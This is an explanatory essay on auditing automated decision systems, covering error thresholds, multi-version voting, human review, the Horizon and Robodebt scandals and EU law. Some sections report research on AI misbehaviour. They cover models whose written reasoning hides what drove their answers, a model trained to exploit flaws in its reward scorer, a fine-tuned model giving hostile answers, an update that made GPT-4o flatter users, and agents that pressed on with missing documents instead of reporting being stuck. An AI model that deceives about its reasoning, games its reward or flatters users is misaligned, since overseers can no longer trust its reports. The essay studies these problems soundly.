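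| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Coverage | Error rate on answered claims | Total mistakes, including staff's | Average cost per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 100% | 1.45% | 145 | 15.5 |
| 95% | 98% | 0.87% | 93 | 10.7 |
| 99.5% | 90% | 0.50% | 85 | 11.5 |

Handing the least certain 2% of claims to staff prevents 52 mistakes, but adding another 8% prevents only eight more, and the extra staff time costs more than this saves. Even the strictest limit leaves an error rate of 0.5%, because the system makes some mistakes on decisions it rates as almost certain.

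This works only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and checked how often a successful run had a higher rating than a failed one. Newer models were generally better at telling the two apart on customer-service tasks. On the research tasks they did not noticeably improve, and some of the latest were worse, although their average confidence became more accurate.

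Agents also seldom decline to continue. Wan and colleagues gave their agents tools for asking a question or reporting that they were stuck, but the agents used them in only seven of 219 failed runs on the longest chains. In Huang and colleagues' test, auditors saw that when a document was missing, some agents did the work with whatever they had instead of leaving the item open.

### Several versions and a vote

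Another way to reduce errors is to have several components make the same decision and take a vote. If three components each err with probability e, independently, and the decision is yes or no, then

chance that the majority is wrong = 3e² − 2e³

With e = 5%, this is 0.7%, about a seventh of the error rate of one component.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and required each version to pass 200 tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

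Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line. The angle between two of the points, seen from the third, is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

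Voting would still have reduced failures. The published counts imply that in an average group of three versions, at least two would fail together on about 37 of the million inputs, while an average single version would fail on about 700, or 19 times as many. If failures had been independent, at least two versions would have failed together on only about one input, so anyone who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

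Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied only one small program and that their result didn't show that voting is useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Cost used to limit the use of multiple versions of a program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with the idea again. But versions written by one model may share its errors, and different models often make the same mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models had more errors in common.

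In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain some of this gap. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

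*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three equally good forecasters with independent errors reduces the typical error by 42%, but at a correlation of 0.77 the reduction is only 8%. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because forecasters who all rightly give an event a 70% chance will all be off by the same amount if it doesn't happen.

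Components are less likely to fail together if they use different evidence, as the ECG algorithm and the blood test did for chest pain. A second algorithm that read the same ECG might have added little.

### Human reviewers

A person who checks a system's decisions is one more component with an error rate, and that rate depends on how often there is something to find. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

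If the same rates applied to insurance claims, a test in which half the claims were wrong would make reviewers look much better than they are in practice. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Based on that test, the insurer would expect its reviewers to miss seven, but they would miss 30. As the system improves and mistakes become rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

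Reviewers can also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to 1% of the other 9,900 claims, they add 99 mistakes. The total is then 129, more than the system would have made without review.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. They tended to beat both partners when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images. A person who is less accurate than an AI can improve its decisions only by recognising which ones to overrule, and this gets harder as the AI makes fewer obvious mistakes.

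Review also takes time, which reduces the benefit of automation. Agents in Huang and colleagues' test typically finished a spreadsheet in seven to 12 minutes, while auditors estimated two to 12 hours for the same work. But the agents wrote long accounts of how they reached an answer and often left unclear what the evidence showed, which made their work slower to check.

An insurer can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting known mistakes among the claims they check. Reviewers also then see mistakes more often, which may help them notice the real ones.

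## Finding the cause of a failure in rules and in learned models

A reviewer who catches a wrong decision has found only one mistake. Whoever runs the system also needs to know what caused it and who else it affected. Auditability is how far people can reconstruct a failure, trace it to a cause and show that they have fixed it. An audit of one wrong decision has six steps:

1. Record: establish what information the system had and which version was running.
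2. Replay: run the case again and see whether the same decision comes out.
3. Locate: find the part that went wrong.
4. Explain: give the reason in terms that the affected person can dispute.
5. Repair: change the faulty part.
6. Confirm: show that the change corrects this decision and similar ones without spoiling others.

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 every four weeks and claims a benefit for people with an income below 1,200 a month. Thirteen payments a year come to about 1,083 a month, so she qualifies, but the benefits office refuses her claim for May.

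### Auditing a rule

If a rule-based program refused the claim, the record has to include her details, the version of the rules and anything the program looked up, such as the income limit. Running the program again with all of these will produce the same refusal, unless the record is incomplete or the hardware failed.

An engineer can print the result of each rule. One rule adds up the wages a worker received between 1 and 31 May. Her employer pays her every four weeks and paid her on the 1st and the 29th, so the total is 2,000. The office can tell her this, and she can reply that the first payment was for work in April. The engineer can fix the rule by multiplying four-weekly pay by 13 and dividing by 12.

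To confirm the repair, the engineer reruns 50,000 old claims through both versions. The versions differ only in the edit, so it must have caused any change in the decisions. If 600 decisions change, all for people with two paydays in a month, the repair worked as intended, and the office has a list of people it may owe money. If 40 other decisions also change, the engineer has found a side effect before it harmed anyone.

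Faults are harder to find in a large program, where two sensible rules may combine badly. But if an older version decided the claim correctly, the engineer can replay the claim on the version halfway between that one and the current one, and keep halving the range. Ten replays are enough to find the change that caused the fault among 1,000 versions, because one replay shows whether a version has the fault.

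Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, had a similar fault. Some claimants' employers paid them early when payday fell on a weekend or holiday, so two months' wages counted as one month's income. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted irrationally by not providing for such cases. The computer program had followed the regulations, so checking it against them would not have revealed the fault.

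### Auditing a learned model

Suppose the office trained a model on past decisions and refuses any claim the model scores as likely to be ineligible. To replay a decision, the office needs a record of the model's exact internal numbers, the software that prepared the claimant's data, and the cut-off. For a language model, the record must also include the full instructions, any documents the system retrieved, and settings such as the temperature. If the office rents the model from a company that later withdraws it, nobody can replay the decision, however good the office's records are.

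A fixed classifier may return the same score on every replay, but a hosted language model's answers can vary with the load on the server, so the engineer has to replay the claim many times. By the rule of three, finding a refusal that occurs in 3% of runs takes about 100 replays.

With a learned model, finding the cause of a failure is the hardest step. Millions or billions of numbers contributed to the score, and none of them is wrong in the way that a rule of "less than 30" is wrong when the policy is "30 or less". Engineers therefore mostly test the model by changing its inputs and observing its outputs.

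One method, called a counterfactual test, is to change a single fact and see whether the decision changes. If the model approves the claim when the two payments are replaced with one of 1,083, the pay pattern caused the refusal. But if either her pay pattern or a recent change of address is enough for the model to refuse her, changing only one of them will not change the decision, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that neither caused the refusal. The altered claim may also be unlike any real one, for example if her bank balance still reflects two payments.

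Another method is to compare error rates between groups. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 12% of eligible people with four-weekly pay and 3% of those with monthly pay. If the groups are otherwise alike, the pay pattern causes about nine in every 12 wrong refusals in the first group, so there is about a 75% chance that it caused hers. That is good evidence of a fault in the model, but much weaker evidence about her claim than a printout of the rule that failed.

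Even when both tests point to the pay pattern, they don't show why the model learned to penalise it. Perhaps clerks used to make the same mistake, or the training data had too few such claims. Engineers can check by retraining the model without the suspect examples, but each check takes another training run, and random choices during training can also change some decisions.

The easiest fix may be outside the model. If ordinary code converts four-weekly pay to a monthly figure before the model receives it, engineers can test that code like any other rule. They still have to check how the model responds to the monthly figure.

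### When a repair breaks something else

Otherwise, the office has to retrain the model, which can make it wrong on claims it used to decide correctly. Engineers call this a regression. The table compares an old and a new model on the same 1,000 claims.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 930 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 30 | 20 |

Suppose retraining a model that decides claims changes 50 decisions and lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, but 20 people who used to get the right decision now get a wrong one. An engineer who edits a rule can check whether each changed decision follows from the edit. After retraining, the changed decisions may have nothing obvious in common, and the engineer can count the newly wrong ones only among claims whose right answer is known.

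In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to work through the problem when asked.

Retraining on a narrow task can also change behaviour that seems unrelated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of the retrained model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as the claim that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The training data was deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates go wrong.

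In April 2025, OpenAI released an ordinary update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. The company thought several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem. This explanation is plausible but much less definite than identifying a faulty line of code.

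### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor can read it like the trace of a rule-based program only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations for such answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

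Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the result as less than 20%, which was true of many kinds of hint but not of the averages.

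Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

A model can also leave out a hint and still give reasoning that affects its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several ways to test whether the reasoning has an effect. Researchers can ask for an answer without the reasoning, insert a mistake into it, reword it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same in every test, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. The paper reports that larger models were generally more faithful on these tests, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) says the evidence of unfaithfulness was stronger for larger models. The original study, by Lanham and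 colleagues at Anthropic, supports the second account on most of its tasks.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, but can be "performative" when the model has already reached one. So if a model has to add up a year of irregular wages to decide a claim, its written reasoning is probably worth reading. But if it could have refused the claim without working through it, the reasoning may be a justification it produced afterwards.

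An auditor can check a stated reason with a counterfactual test. *Position* (2026) describes a version in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the model's behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the stated reason for a refusal is high income but the model still refuses when the income is zero, the office shouldn't give income as the reason.

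### Looking inside the model

Researchers use interpretability tools to try to find the cause of a failure in a model's internal calculations, without relying on what the model writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas and replaced it with activity that represented California, much as a programmer might change one line of a program and run it again. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

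They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. They could tell that this explanation was false only because they had traced the calculation, since the sum itself was correct.

The best evidence that such access helps an audit comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and because the successful ones could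 also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours, and the method captured only part of the model's calculation. A benefit claim with pages of bank statements would be far harder to trace. For now, such methods are better suited to investigating a serious fault in a model than to explaining thousands of individual benefit refusals.

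### Horizon: a program that only one side could audit

Two government scandals show that people can miss the cause of a failure even in a system of rules, which seems much easier to audit than a learned model. The first concerns Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in 1999. Its faults made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters who ran those branches.

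Horizon was conventional software, and its supplier, Fujitsu, could trace at least some of the faults. In 2015, a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, and each further press of Enter recorded the delivery again. Horizon ended up with four deliveries instead of one, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. When Fujitsu investigated, it found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches over the previous five years.

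The subpostmasters couldn't do this themselves. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office resisted handing it over and at one point called it a "red herring". According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, subpostmasters also lacked the computing and accounting skills to find the faults. One subpostmaster, Seema Misra, repeatedly asked for more data before her 2010 trial, and went to prison while pregnant. In 2013, a lawyer advising the Post Office warned that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had not told courts about bugs he knew of. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, so even a complete record might not have shown what the subpostmaster had done.

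Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon's false figures, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) acknowledges. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had contained many faults, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. Parliament quashed most of the others by legislation in 2024. Britain's benefits department separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review of those cases was still facing delays.

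### The presumption that computers work

The law made Horizon's evidence harder to dispute. From 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, decided in 1997 that this requirement served "no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system.

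The presumption is also a poor guide to whether a particular result is right. Suppose 10,000 branches file 120,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software gets 99.95% of them right but creates false shortfalls in the other 60. If theft causes another 40 shortfalls, software errors cause 60 of the 100, even though the software is nearly always right.

In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on changing the presumption. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it argued that the Post Office convictions came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which a new presumption would not prevent. This is partly right, since a prosecutor willing to hide an error log might also have vouched for the computer. But requiring some proof that the computer was reliable would have given defendants a chance to ask for the log. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) start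 from the premise that every significant program contains many bugs, and recommend a two-stage process for disclosing computer records to the other side.

Reform has been slow. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February proposal, supported by the legal charity JUSTICE, to bring back the 1984 requirement. On 10 March, Baroness Chakrabarti moved a milder version in the House of Lords. Her version would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge. She withdrew it after the minister indicated a preference for changing court procedure instead.

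On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those procedures, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers involved. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove that a computer worked in every case. This is a good objection to the February proposal but hardly applies to the March one, which required no proof for unchallenged evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, also told the Lords that France, Germany and India had stricter rules and that their courts had not ground to a halt.

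The draft was modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions that already exist. One condition requires proof that the information people entered into a computer was accurate, but such proof would not reveal a fault in the program. The committee's next rules, made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay section, where the draft would have gone. Neither the Act nor those rules removed the presumption.

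Any reform would also have to specify which computer evidence it covers. The Ministry of Justice suggested including AI and accounting programs such as Horizon, but leaving out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The line is not obvious, since a breathalyser also uses software to calculate its result. American courts face a similar question. In May 2026, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence but postponed a decision so it could study the rule further.

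### Robodebt: correct arithmetic and an unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a different way. From 2015 to 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office often had only a yearly total, so the system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income.

Suppose someone earns 2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the other half. While out of work, they receive a benefit of 500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 100. The system averages their yearly earnings of 26,000 to 1,000 a fortnight and calculates that each benefit payment was 450 too high. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of 5,850, although they owe nothing.

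An engineer who replayed this case would get the same debt every time and find no fault in the code. The scheme was at fault because the law didn't allow the government to establish a debt from an average alone. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against such debts in several cases from 2017, but the rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier. This put the burden of proof on them, much as the presumption about computers had put it on subpostmasters.

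The government conceded a test case in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Both systems were deterministic, so whoever controlled them could easily replay their decisions. But to challenge those decisions, the people accused also needed access to the system or someone who could test it for them, reliable logs that included known faults, disclosure of unfavourable findings, and somebody with the skill and money to bring the challenge. The 555 people who sued the Post Office settled for £57.75 million, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it. A learned model that has complete records and is open to independent testing could be easier to challenge than Horizon was.

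### What the law requires people to keep and explain

Under the EU AI Act, systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits are generally high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 86 entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

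The amendment of July 2026 postponed the logging duties and accuracy requirements for these systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rules for classifying them, so people probably can't rely on it before then either.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires "meaningful information" about fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained this duty in a case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The court said the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have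 changed the result might be. If the company claimed that this would reveal trade secrets, a court or regulator would have to weigh the company's interests against the customer's.

A learned model can meet that standard if counterfactual tests on it are reliable. The benefits office could tell the woman that the model would have approved her claim if her employer had paid her monthly. Giving her a language model's written reasoning would be riskier, since the real cause might not appear in it.

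Logs that satisfy the AI Act may still lack the detail needed for an audit. Article 12 requires systems to log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. An office might comply by storing the time, the model version and the score, without the claimant's full data or a working copy of the model, and then nobody could replay the decision. Under the GDPR, organisations also can't keep personal data longer than necessary, so an office needs a good reason to keep complete records, such as a pending appeal. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an audit, because a claimant may take longer than that to learn that other people had the same problem.
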